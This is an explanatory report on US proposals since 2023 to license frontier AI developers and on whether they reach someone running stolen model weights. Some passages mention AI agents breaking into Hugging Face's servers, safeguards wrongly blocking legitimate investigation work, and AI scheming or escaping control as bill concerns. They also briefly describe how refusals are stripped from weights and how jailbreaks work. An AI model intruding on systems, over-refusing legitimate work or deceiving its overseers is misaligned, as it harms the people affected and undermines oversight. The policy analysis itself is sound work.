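# Licensing frontier AI developers and the problem of stolen model weights

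## What a license is, and what is taken when a model is stolen

Frontier AI licensing is the proposal that a company should need government permission before it trains or releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since 2023, American senators, academic researchers and AI companies have put forward versions of it. Some compare it to the regulation of medicines. A firm may not sell a vaccine until a regulator has reviewed the evidence for it, and they argue that the developer of a sufficiently dangerous model should face a similar check.

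The comparison is imperfect in one respect. Someone who steals a crate of vaccine gets only the doses in that crate. A trained AI model is a computer file, so someone who copies it can run the model as often as they like, make further copies, and never deal with the regulator.

### What weights are

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *weights* are the numbers inside the function, and current models have billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous amounts of text and other data, until the outputs become useful. The developer then saves the numbers as a file. Anyone who has the file, the general design of the function (its architecture) and suitable computers can run the model.

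A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), an American research organization that interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect them. A few ordinary hard drives would hold that much, but RAND says the size helps defenders because it makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block.

The file holds the result of nearly all the money spent making the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND estimated the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15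 trillion tokens.

A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights because it is much less information and many more employees have to know it. The thief might also be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that access to weights can reveal some of the methods that went into them, which could help a rival developer with its next model. The same study contrasts weights with research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Weights are a single object that a company can isolate on a few servers, which is a large part of why it is realistic to demand that the company guard them.

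"Theft" is a slightly odd word for copying a file, because the developer still has the original in working order and can go on selling access to it without noticing anything. Recovering a stolen copy also means little, since it does not show that there are no others. Bengio and colleagues make this point about models whose developers publish them on purpose: websites that host the files can take them down, which stops casual users, but determined people will find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The same is true of a stolen file once the thief has passed it on.

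### What stays behind on the developer's servers

Most customers of a leading AI company never have access to the model's weights. They send requests to a model running on computers the company controls, and many of the safeguards operate there. Filters screen requests and answers, monitoring systems look for patterns of misuse, and staff close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that in 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic said that it had banned and reported the accounts involved and had used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because the users were on its system, whereas users running a copy on their own machines would have had no account to ban.

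Refusals are a partial exception. A developer trains its model to turn down certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights, so it is stolen with them. But a determined holder can soon remove the refusals. The methods Bengio and colleagues list are further training on harmful examples, deleting the parts of the code that block harmful uses, and undoing the earlier safety training. One technique for removing refusals is called "abliteration", and CBS News found more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Anyone may download those models, but the technique needs only the weights, so a thief could use it too.

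A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't get the developer's later corrections or its next model. Bengio and colleagues note that a holder of stolen weights has no reputation, legal standing or customers to protect, and that these concerns are among those that currently push developers to release their models with care.

### Three things that resemble weight theft

Bengio and colleagues rank the degrees of access that developers give to their models, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through chatbots and paid connections for other companies' software, to models whose files anyone can download. A thief obtains the files without the developer's consent, and at first only the thief has them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts one leak of a leading model, arguably two.

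Unauthorized use of a model on the developer's servers is less serious than theft of the model. Someone might log in with stolen credentials, or word a request so that the model answers when it would normally refuse (a "jailbreak"). But the model stays on those servers, where the developer can still see the traffic, fix the weakness and cut the user off. A regulator also knows which company to contact.

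*Distillation* is training a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" model by using the teacher's outputs. It can copy some of the teacher's abilities, sometimes a good part of them, without copying its weights. The distiller still has to do some training on their own computers, and ends up with a different set of weights that approximates the original model. This matters for licensing because a rule about who may train a model could in principle cover a distiller, but not someone who copies finished weights, since copying involves no training.

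An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Publishing weights is lawful, and many companies choose to do it. Researchers can study such a model, small firms can adapt it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation, because the safeguards on the leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Theft is no longer an issue once a model's weights are public. RAND observes that securing particular copies then has no value.

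Open-weight models limit what a thief gains by stealing closed weights, because the thief could download an open model instead. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. The thief gains roughly that lead, and its value to the thief depends on whether the newest models can do something dangerous that last year's could not.

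Some developers publish weights under terms of use that they call a license, as Meta does with its Llama models. This kind of license is a private arrangement between the owner of a work and its users, while the dispute over licensing AI developers is about permission from the state.

### What a license is

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) defines a permit as an agency's grant of "permission to do that which would otherwise be statutorily prohibited". A license in this sense requires a law that forbids an activity to everyone and an official who lifts the ban for particular applicants, usually on conditions. A vaccine maker, for example, has to submit its studies, its manufacturing details and a draft label, then wait for a review and sometimes an inspection. It can lose the permission if it later breaks the conditions.

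Biber and Ruhl, who write about American administrative law, place permits on a range from complete exemption to complete prohibition. "General" permits, near the exempt end, allow a whole class of activity until the agency objects in a particular case. With "specific" permits, near the other end, the activity is forbidden until the agency approves the individual applicant. People who want to license frontier AI nearly always mean specific permits. These are more burdensome for everyone, and Biber and Ruhl think they are justified mainly where the potential harm or benefit of a single decision is large.

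A license combines a ban that applies to everyone with conditions (test the model, report accidents, guard the file) that apply only to those who have obtained permission. The conditions therefore never apply to a thief, and whether the ban covers what the thief does depends on exactly what the law forbids.

Several other instruments are close relatives of licensing:

| Instrument | What it requires | Example from another industry |
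| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Put your name and certain facts on an official list | A company selling shares to the public registers them with the securities regulator |
| Notification | Tell the authority that something has happened or is about to | A maker of medical devices reports deaths and serious injuries to the US Food and Drug Administration |
| Audit | Let someone check whether you comply with a standard | Outside accountants examine a bank's books |
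| Liability | Pay for the harm afterward | A carmaker compensates the victims of a faulty brake |
| Export license | Get permission before a controlled item or technology goes to a foreign country or person | A maker of military night-vision equipment applies before shipping it abroad |

Whether a scheme is called a license or a registration is not a reliable guide to how it works. Biber and Ruhl note that the US Administrative Procedure Act counts registrations and charters as forms of license. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) points out that the US "registration" of a pesticide is really an approval that depends on weighing costs and benefits. A safer test is whether an official can refuse permission in advance. An official can refuse a license, but under plain registration the firm may go ahead once it files its papers, and the state gets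 information. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) draws much the same line, treating registration and reporting as ways to show regulators what developers are doing, and licensing as one possible way to make developers comply with safety standards.

In practice governments combine these instruments. American makers of medical devices all have to register, and those with riskier products also need approval before sale. An audit is often a condition of a license. All of these instruments have to be enforced. Sponsors of clinical trials, for example, must record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study which found that almost 55 percent of the sampled trials had broken the reporting rules and that officials had shied away from punishing anyone, even though the government knew who the sponsors were.

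An export license is a license in the full sense, but the underlying ban is on sending an item across a border or transferring it to a foreign recipient. A firm may be free to make and use an item at home but still need permission to send it to a customer abroad.

### The four things a license can attach to

A licensing law has to specify what requires a license, and the phrase "licensing AI" leaves this open. Guha and colleagues found some proposals that would license companies, others that would license the development or release of models, and one, from Microsoft, that would license data centers too. A law could also require a license to possess a model.

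A license can attach to an *entity*, like the charter a bank needs to operate. An AI license of this kind would cover a developer as a whole, whichever models it makes, and could set conditions on how the company vets its staff and protects its files. Someone who steals a model is not running an AI company, so they would have no reason to apply.

A license can attach to an *activity*, as the vaccine license attaches to selling. For AI, the activity could be training a model or releasing it, and most of the proposals that Guha and colleagues reviewed concern release. The case for licensing training as well is partly that a dangerous model can be stolen before its developer releases it, so a check at release may come too late. But someone who copies finished weights has not trained a model, and if they use it in private they have not released one. They have very likely broken laws against hacking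 and the theft of trade secrets, but they may not have broken the licensing law.

A license can attach to a *thing*. Some American states require a license for a gun, and anyone who needs one and lacks it commits an offense by keeping the gun, however they got it. Likewise, a law that required a license to possess the weights of certain models would put every unlicensed holder in breach for as long as they kept the file. Such a law would have to define the models it covers, which is awkward because software changes. Developers update their models frequently, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough that the developer should have to apply again. If a thief retrains a stolen copy, at some point it is also arguable whether the file is still the model that the law described.

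Finally, a license can attach to a *facility*, as when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a commercial reactor. The AI counterpart is the data center, whose operator would need the license. That operator may have no connection with the developer or the thief, but the thief may want to use its computers.

The complaint that a thief is outside the licensing system is correct if the license is for training a model. If possessing the model also requires a license, the thief is legally covered, though the complaint may still hold in practice if nobody can find the thief. Licensing works on people who apply for a license, which leaves open what it can do about someone who already has the file and never will apply.

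## The proposals since 2023: who would need a license, and for what

The idea of licensing AI developers reached a wide audience on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When a senator asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control. In his written statement, which was more guarded, he suggested that the government consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold.

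The industry did not agree on this even then. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, argued for rules on particular uses of AI instead of rules on the technology. But Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, had called for licensing at a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing in April. He wanted the government to be able to rule that models above a certain size and capability could not be freely shared around the world, and he wanted guarantees about their security before anyone deployed them. In May Microsoft proposed licenses for highly capable models and for the data centers where companies train and run them. Licensed data centers would have had to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security. Matheny and Microsoft were already proposing to use licensing to help keep models out of the wrong hands, while Altman's answer was mostly about what a model might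 do.

Two years later, on May 8, 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee, when asked about a system in which the government approves AI models in advance, that it would be "disastrous". That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 proposal, because a license that an agency grants before a company develops or releases a model is a form of advance approval. The contradiction is a little weaker because his proposal covered only the most capable models and the 2025 question was about a heavy-handed system on European lines.

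OpenAI changed its position again in September 2026. That month Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and that President Trump dismissed the calls. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI was pressing for mandatory national safety rules. Such rules do not have to require a license. American carmakers, for example, must meet federal safety standards, but they certify their own cars and no official approves each model before it goes on sale. Judging by Reuters's description, OpenAI's current position lies somewhere between Altman's two statements to the Senate.

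### The frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Researchers and senators began to work out the details within months of Altman's first appearance. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues considered one license for developing a frontier model and another for deploying it (making it available for use). They surveyed the options without settling on one scheme.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and the senior Republican of the subcommittee that had heard Altman, followed in September with a short framework, published by Blumenthal's office. They proposed a "licensing regime" run by an independent oversight body. It would cover companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models are used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. The framework did not set a computing-power threshold.

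The framework uses the word "license" loosely. Companies would "register" with the oversight body, and their license would depend on having programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents. The body could audit companies that sought a license. The two senators did not specify when it could refuse a license, so the scheme might have amounted to mere registration.

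Blumenthal and Hawley's list of license conditions does not mention protecting the weights. A regulator might have read that duty into "risk management", but a company could have argued that it met every condition while storing its weights on a badly defended server. Under a separate heading, they recommended export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversary nations. They therefore left foreign acquisition of American models to trade law and used the license to govern how American companies treat their users and the public.

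In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), an article for the legal website Lawfare, RAND policy analyst Gregory Smith proposed making security part of the license. He divided frontier model development into assembling the hardware, training, and deployment, and argued that policymakers could require a license for each. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers, and OpenAI would need one to train a model in an approved data center. OpenAI would then apply for another to offer the finished model to customers.

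Smith also described less burdensome variants. A government could issue a single license before development begins, with conditions that last through training and deployment. Or it could require a license only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. The second variant gives a developer a reason to be careful during training, because it could lose the right to sell the product if it is careless. But officials would still check only at the deployment stage, and in Smith's own example a competing country steals a model from a badly secured data center before then.

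Under the security terms he suggested, developers would train only in secure facilities on secure hardware, control who has access to the model, run programs to detect disloyal employees, and protect the weights at the hardware level. He also wanted regular testing for dangerous capabilities during training, before release and afterward, although he conceded that the science of such testing was in its infancy. His main worry about the regulator was that it would have little chance of keeping up if it could not react quickly to new developments.

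In April 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King offered the first detailed framework from Congress to make theft an explicit concern. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, the framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and only models more advanced than any that then existed.

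The text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the total number of calculations. The model must also be general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the number from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but every bill described below uses the same number.

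Like Smith, the four senators worked through hardware, development and deployment, but they required a license only for deployment:

- *Hardware.* Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers are, foreign ones especially.
- *Development.* Developers would notify the oversight body before they begin training. They would also build in safeguards and follow cybersecurity standards, so that nobody leaks or steals the model.
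- *Deployment.* Developers would need a license before release, and the evaluation would look only at safeguards against the four named threats.

The release license would come in tiers. A developer might be allowed to publish the weights of a low-risk model for anyone to download, but to offer a riskier model only to vetted customers or for limited public use. This sensibly matches access to danger, but the models with the narrowest licenses are also the ones a thief would gain most from stealing. The senators relied on the development stage's cybersecurity standards to prevent theft, and those standards were not a condition of any license. A developer that broke them would presumably have faced some penalty, but the framework does not name one.

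The senators also left the choice of regulator open, listing four possibilities: a coordinating body made up of several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, and a new agency. AGORA mistakenly lists the framework as enacted. It was a set of ideas attached to a letter, and Romney's office invited comments on it until May 17, 2024.

### The bills of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, the same four senators and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, introduced the framework as a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They no longer called the permission a license, and they also changed the procedure.

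The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, headed by a new Under Secretary. The office would design a test of whether a model increases chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a frontier model. A developer that wanted to deploy a covered model would run the test itself and send in the results with a written notice. The Under Secretary could then open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, the Under Secretary could prohibit the deployment, with an explanation. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each of which could take another 90 days.

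The April framework barred developers from releasing a model until an official approved it. The December bill allowed but did not require an official to review the model, and the developer could release it if the official did nothing. The bill set no waiting period, although the Secretary could have added one by regulation. Its approach was closer to one of Biber and Ruhl's general permits than to a vaccine maker's license, but an official could still refuse permission in advance.

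The bill has stronger security provisions than the framework. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps protect American networks, would work with the National Security Agency and others on standards for safeguarding weights. Developers would have to implement the standards and report on their progress, and the reporting procedures could include ways for the new office to verify those reports. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have to collect information on the names, locations and true owners of their foreign customers.

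The bill would require owners of very large data centers to report the facilities' locations. It sets the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full capacity.

The definition of a covered model requires it to be "accessible to users in the United States", which fits badly with the security duty. Read literally, this excludes models still in training, because no user has access to them yet, and their developers would not have to meet security standards during the period that worried Smith. The drafters probably did not intend this, since they defined a developer to include anyone who takes steps to start a training run. A court would have had to choose between the two readings.

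Violating any provision could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, about the cost of developing a leading model. Only people who knowingly deployed a model after the Under Secretary had prohibited it could be imprisoned, for up to ten years. The senators introduced the bill on December 19, two weeks before that Congress ended, and AGORA lists it as defunct. Romney left the Senate in January 2025.

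Blumenthal and Hawley proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* describes a program in the Energy Department that would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could not deploy such a model in interstate or foreign commerce until it met the program's criteria, and would owe $1 million for each day it deployed the model before then. Testers would search for vulnerabilities, bring in outside evaluators, and examine the training data and weights.

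This is effectively a license, and a stricter one than the 2024 bill offers, because the developer has to wait for clearance. It is also broader. Nextgov lists public safety and civil liberties among the concerns, alongside national security. CongressDocket, a site that summarizes bills, reports that "adverse AI incident" would include loss of control over a system, the risk that adversaries turn it into a weapon, and "scheming", meaning that the system deceives the people in charge of it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it. Nextgov's account does not mention any duty to protect weights from theft, and having officials examine the weights gives more people access to them.

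### The FRONTIER Act

The leading bill of 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not license developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the bill grew out of a broader 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and then split up among the House committees.

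This bill would license the inspectors of AI developers, not the developers themselves. An "independent verification organization" would need a license from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would submit a plan for judging developers, and the Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the organization had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless the organization had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

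"Safe" here means that the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

What a developer must do depends on its size:

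| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, including theft of weights, within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly outside audit, and register |
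| Very large frontier developer | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

Registration is the closest thing to permission that a developer would need. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to pay a fee and keep a current statement on file with its names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Under Secretary has no stated power to reject a truthful and complete statement. The fine for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, or less than $4 million a year, which is small for a company that by definition has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

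The bill's strongest powers are its emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgment and would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a fresh finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan adds that a verification organization that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

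An order of this kind can stop a developer altogether, but only when disaster is near. A license lets an official intervene earlier, while the developer still has time to fix problems. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has advocated independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for the government to have tools that push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

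The sponsors paid more attention to theft than most of their predecessors. A large developer's safety framework must cover cybersecurity for its unpublished weights, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for it. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's storage of a model, so it ought to cover the chance that someone steals a badly guarded model and uses it in an attack. A smaller frontier developer, one that has trained a model above the threshold but spent less than $1 billion, would have no such security duty and would only have to report a theft.

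### The Senate negotiations and other bills

In the same months, senators were working on something closer to a license. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. Under the terms described in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan 2026), developers would have a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models that it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

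Under a duty of care, a court decides after the event whether a company was careful enough, so the company has to guess in advance what the court will think. A power to block lets officials act before release, as a license does. If the final text requires developers to submit models and wait, it will in effect be a release license. If it only lets officials step in when they notice a problem, it will resemble the 2024 bill.

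Other proposals from 2026 would regulate AI without licenses. According to WLRN, a House bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down, for example by cutting off users' access. Such a switch would work on the developer's own servers, so it would not stop a thief running a copy elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying "superintelligence".

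### Comparing the proposals

The table compares the company proposals, Smith's scheme, the two Senate frameworks and the bills. The last column concerns someone who only runs a stolen copy of a model, without having trained or released it.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Trigger | Security condition | Penalty | Does the wording cover someone who only runs a stolen copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
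| Altman's testimony (2023) | "Any effort" above a scale of capabilities | Capability; no figure | None on theft by people | Loss of the license | Unclear, because "effort" has no definition |
| Microsoft's plan (2023) | Highly capable models, and the data centers that train and run them | Capability; no figure | Yes, for data centers | No amounts | No, though the operator of a data center would be covered |
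| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developing advanced general-purpose or high-risk models | Examples only: GPT-4, facial recognition | None listed | Official enforcement and private lawsuits; no amounts | No |
| Smith's scheme (2024) | Data centers, training, deployment | Frontier models; no figure | Yes, at each stage | None given | No, though the operator of a data center would be covered |
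| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework (2024) | Release, in tiers | More than 10^26 operations, plus general or specified dangerous uses | Yes, during development | None given | No |
| 2024 Senate bill | Nothing in advance, but officials may prohibit release | More than 10^26 operations, a similar test of uses, and access for US users | Yes, standards for protecting weights | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years' prison for releasing a prohibited model | No, unless they also fine-tune it |
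| 2025 Senate bill | Release, until the model meets federal criteria | More than 10^26 operations | None in Nextgov's account | $1 million a day | Apparently not, unless they also modify it |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Acting as a verification organization; large developers register | More than 10^26 operations; more duties with size | Yes, for large developers | Up to $1 million a day; for emergency orders, up to $10 million a day and 10 years' prison | No, unless they have trained a frontier model of their own |
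| Senate negotiations (2026) | Release, which officials could block | "Most advanced capabilities" | No published text | No published text | No published text |

The answers in the last column are mostly "no" because the drafters attached the duties to developers. They define "developer" differently, however, which leads to some odd results.

The 2024 Senate bill defines a developer as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. A thief who fine-tuned a stolen model, training it a little further to remove its refusals, would therefore become a developer and have to meet security standards and report to the government. Those duties would not apply to a thief who left the model unchanged. Because the bill also defines "deploy" as something a developer does, that thief could sell access to the model without deploying it as the bill defines the term. A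 prosecutor might argue that copying a file "creates" a model, but that seems a stretch.

The 2025 bill appears to work similarly. According to CongressDocket's summary, it defines a developer as a person who designs, produces or modifies a covered system. Modification might cover more than fine-tuning, since some methods of removing refusals edit the weights directly, without further training.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower definition, under which a frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using the specified amount of computing power. Someone who fine-tunes a stolen model uses a tiny fraction of that. The bill counts the original training run together with later modifications to determine whether a model is above the threshold. A lawyer could therefore argue that the thief has trained a frontier model, but the more natural reading is that the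 thief has not.

The definition does cover one kind of thief, a company that is already a frontier developer because it has a frontier model of its own. If such a company stole a competitor's weights and ran them in secret, the Secretary could order it to stop, because the emergency power covers a developer's internal use of "a frontier model", whether or not the developer trained it. The government would have to know about the theft and be able to enforce the order.

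The sponsors also tried to stop developers from evading an emergency order by altering the model. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order covers any version with modified weights and any later model trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, as in distillation. The order would therefore seem to cover a stolen copy. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A thief acting alone is none of these, so the Secretary would need some other law to bind the thief.

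### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

None of the licensing proposals had become law by the beginning of December. The two Senate frameworks had served as drafts for later bills, and the 2024 bill had lapsed when its Congress ended. In February 2026, AGORA still listed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as only proposed. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when that Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

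The FRONTIER Act faces the same deadline. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the pieces of the larger package might reach a floor vote in December, Saxena reported. Trahan has taken the lead since the election. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that she is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits from companies that use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would require developers to get a license.

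Trahan would also change the bill's effect on the states. The July text would bar states from placing new transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting obligations on developers. It would probably also bar states from setting up their own licensing systems, because the forbidden subjects include outside checks on whether a developer has obtained an approval required before training or release. Trahan's version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so a state might be able to license developers even if Congress does not. Democrats will control 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

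The Senate negotiations are harder to classify. Two of the three negotiators, Thune and Cruz, are Republicans who will lose their positions as majority leader and committee chair in January. A power to block releases has support outside the talks. A roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, calls for mandatory incident reporting, liability rules, and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

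How the House organizes its work on AI could slow legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

Any bill the Democrats write will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and the Democrats will have 56. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

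## The objection that licensing binds only firms that can be identified

Most of the proposals since 2023 put their duties on companies that build models. Skeptics of licensing replied almost at once that some of the people who have a powerful model will never come near the licensing office. Applied to stolen weights, the objection goes like this:

1. A licensing rule binds only those who apply for a license, or whom the state can force to apply.
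2. Someone with stolen weights will not apply, and is hidden or abroad, so the state can't force them.
3. The stolen copy does what the licensed model does, without the license's conditions.
4. So the rule misses the most dangerous holders and burdens everyone else.

Different skeptics made different parts of this argument, and some were thinking of people who train their own models without permission, which is a different problem from theft.

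### What the skeptics wrote

The best-known statement of the objection, which concerns training, came in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) wrote that "malicious actors can simply ignore the licensing requirements and proceed with training AI models". Their argument rested on falling costs. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper. Falcon, one of the best open language models of mid-2023, was trained in two months on fewer than 400 chips, at a cost they put at under $1 million. They concluded that licensing would work for a few years at most, because too many people would soon be able to afford to train a model at any given level of capability.

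The two computer scientists also considered making data centers report customers who use a lot of computing power. They thought this would require increasingly intrusive surveillance as computing costs fell, along with an unprecedented degree of international cooperation.

The objection applies only partly to theft. Theft makes the regulator's problem worse in one way, because a thief doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper. But while someone who trains a model from scratch may never deal with a licensed company, a thief has to take the weights from someone. If that is a licensee, the regulator can already identify the company and tell it how to store the weights.

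A few weeks later Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, responded to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that had discussed licenses for development and deployment. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he predicted that if the law confined the public to restricted services like ChatGPT, people who wanted the full model would train their own or "exfiltrate existing ones through blackmail, bribery, or theft". He expected the weights to end up with big companies, governments, organized crime and "everyone that accesses darknet sites where hackers distribute those weights". (Darknet sites can be reached only with anonymizing software.) He added in a footnote that if training became too expensive for most companies, theft would be their only way to compete.

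Howard thinks licensing would create thieves as well as miss them, because it would close the legal route to the full model. I doubt a license would add much to the temptation to steal, since the leading closed developers already keep their weights private although no licensing law requires it. It would add something if it stopped companies from publishing weights they would otherwise have released. Whether it did would depend on its terms. The tiered license that Romney and his colleagues proposed in 2024 might still have let developers publish low-risk models.

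Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes a later version of the same argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves use to places where nobody can monitor it. He cites, among other evidence, a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. But an employee using a forbidden chatbot differs greatly from a criminal using a stolen model, so the survey is better evidence that people get around restrictions than that restrictions lead to theft. Gomes also accepts that a supervised and subsidized service would not win over people determined to evade oversight.

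Some supporters of regulation accept part of this objection. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose rules for the largest developers, for example those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They admit that such rules would cover too little if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Strict rules on using and possessing powerful models might then be necessary, but they think these would threaten personal liberty and doubt they would work without intensive cooperation between states. They say they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate the remaining risks from such models.

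### Complaints that have nothing to do with thieves

People who raise this objection usually have other reasons for opposing licenses, which are easy to confuse with the claim about thieves. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. They also worried that if thousands of applications relied on one company's model, a single security flaw would affect them all. Howard feared a licensing board with the final say over who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

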